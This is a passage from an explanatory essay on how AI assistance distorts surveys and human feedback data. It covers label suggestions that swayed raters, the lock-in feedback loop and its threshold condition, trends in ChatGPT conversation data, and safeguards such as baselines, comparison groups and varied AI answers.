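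This would mislead anyone who used the labels to find out what mattered to New Yorkers. Unaided raters marked 4 of the 200 excerpts as showing that people based their vaccination decisions on data. Raters who saw the suggestions marked 19. GPT-4 also appeared more accurate when the researchers graded it against labels it had influenced. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

Raters who saw suggestions took no less time than those who didn't and failed about as many attention checks, so laziness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. They may have noticed themes they would otherwise have missed, in which case some of the new labels were improvements. But the researchers had no independent standard for deciding which labels were right. Agreement among raters, the usual sign of reliability, doesn't help either, because it rises whenever they all see the same suggestion.

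People who rate chatbot answers share biases even when they don't use an AI assistant. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews research finding that people prefer answers that agree with them and judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Models trained to imitate human raters favour longer answers. On *compar:IA* (2026), a French government website where the public compares chatbots, some visitors may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. A developer can't remove biases like these by recruiting more raters, because the biases push raters' judgments in the same direction.

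### Narrower views and the loop back into training

Several studies have found that people's writing becomes more alike when AI helps them, and *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how this could build up over repeated use. The model's two main variables are whether people share one assistant or have personalised ones, and whether the assistant later learns from what they write. But similar writing doesn't prove that people have similar values, and Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that current measurements don't yet provide strong enough evidence that AI is homogenising human thought.

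Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, come closest to studying the effect on values outside a laboratory. They object that developers treat people's preferences as independent evidence, as though earlier models had done nothing to shape them. In their model, people repeatedly tell an AI system what they believe, and the system combines their beliefs and reports the result back. Each person takes the report as new evidence, although it partly contains her own earlier belief. Beliefs settle on something false if

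(number of users) × (the AI's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the AI) > 1

Here a trust of 0.1 means treating a belief as a tenth as precise as reported. With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 on each side is enough. This happens even though everyone keeps receiving new private evidence, because the recycled evidence grows faster. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust tends to fall as a group grows. For example, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. The condition may therefore be harder to meet with a billion users than it first appears.

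They then looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 conversations that people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the users' own messages were on moral, political and religious subjects. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. By their main measure, the trend also turned downward on each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

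The timing fits the theory, since each new version had learned from more recent human writing. But a new version differs in many other ways, and people may have started using it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised trials.

Feedback could also produce several separate signals instead of one. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. They trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, with 90 per cent of one model's feedback coming from Republicans and 90 per cent of the other's from Democrats. The two models then disagreed on 12 to 41 per cent of new questions that divide the parties, depending on the type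 of model. The researchers intended this as a stress test, and real audiences are unlikely to be so lopsided. In a small model, pooling feedback from the whole population reduced the disagreement from 32 to 4 per cent. But pooling also makes people's values harder to measure, because it gives everyone a more similar adviser.

No study seems to have measured the whole loop in real people. Such a study would have to show that AI advice changed what people said they valued, that a developer trained a model on the changed answers, and that the new model changed people's answers again. Experiments have measured the first step, and Schroeder and colleagues' raters show how AI influence can get into the data developers use. The evidence for repeated rounds of influence and retraining consists of models, simulations and the suggestive timing in the ChatGPT conversations.

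### Protecting the measurements

The simplest protection is to record people's views before an AI system can influence them. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, including people who don't use AI, and treats the results as a baseline for later surveys. This is an early measurement, but ChatGPT had been available for three years by then, so AI had probably already influenced some people's views. A baseline also can't separate AI's influence from other causes of changing views, such as a recession or a war, and it can't cover questions nobody thought to ask at the time.

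A comparison group with little AI use controls for the recession and the war, which affect both groups. This group can be small. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people surveyed had never seen the AI's answer. Their average would be worth 50 independent answers, while the average of the other 950 would be worth only 1.6.

It is difficult to find 50 people who are otherwise similar. In Anthropic's survey, 70 per cent of people who didn't use AI feared it would lead to job losses, compared with 54 per cent of those who used it at work every day. Using AI may have reassured people, or people who were already less worried may have been quicker to adopt it. The gap was smaller on government involvement in AI, which 74 per cent of the heaviest users and 71 per cent of everyone else supported. A developer could avoid the problem of finding similar people by paying a randomly chosen group to give up AI for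 a month, though they would keep opinions they had already formed with its help and would still read posts that AI had written.

Giving people different AI answers prevents one error from reaching everyone. If ten versions with unrelated errors each advised 100 of the 1,000 people, and people relied on the AI as heavily as before, the average of their answers would be worth about 16 independent answers instead of 1.6. If the versions' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be worth only about 3. As with Lu and colleagues' varied predictions, the gain depends on the versions making different mistakes.

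Personalisation is a doubtful way to get this variety. In Qiu and colleagues' model, even an assistant with a single user can lock in a false belief by repeating her own views back to her. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked chatbots for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they dealt with AI came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the chatbot was personalised.

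Slower retraining, which made learning more robust in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, delays when AI-influenced answers are used to train the system that influenced them. It doesn't remove that influence from the survey, because everyone keeps seeing the same AI answer between updates. A developer could also use ratings collected before a model's release, which that model can't have affected. Those ratings will become dated, but comparing them with newer ones would show how far preferences had moved.

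With a record of what the AI told people, the analyst has the y she needs for the subtraction. She also needs k, and to keep even half the value of the 1,000 answers, she has to know it to within about 3 per cent, or between roughly 0.194 and 0.206. She could estimate k with an experiment that randomly varied the AI's answer, but people rely on AI to different degrees and on some subjects more than others. Even a rough correction is worthwhile, though, since 25 independent answers are much better than 1.6.

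Sehgal and colleagues' study shows that researchers can link such records to people's survey answers with their consent, but may lose many participants in doing so. Of 767 ChatGPT users who had donated their histories, only 425 went on to share their Prolific records. People willing to hand over private conversations may also differ in their values from people who aren't, and a log from one company leaves out users' conversations with other companies' AIs.

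Subtraction has a further drawback when the subject is values, because it removes everything the AI contributed, including facts that people were glad to learn. It would restore the mistake of the woman who had overestimated the cost of a basic income. It would be better to keep both of her answers and the conversation that came between them, then ask her again a few weeks later, without AI, once she has heard the strongest case on the other side. If her new view survives and she can explain it, that is some evidence of learning, though people can also give good reasons for opinions that somebody talked them into. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar but broader proposal, to measure how AI changes people's preferences over time and decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.
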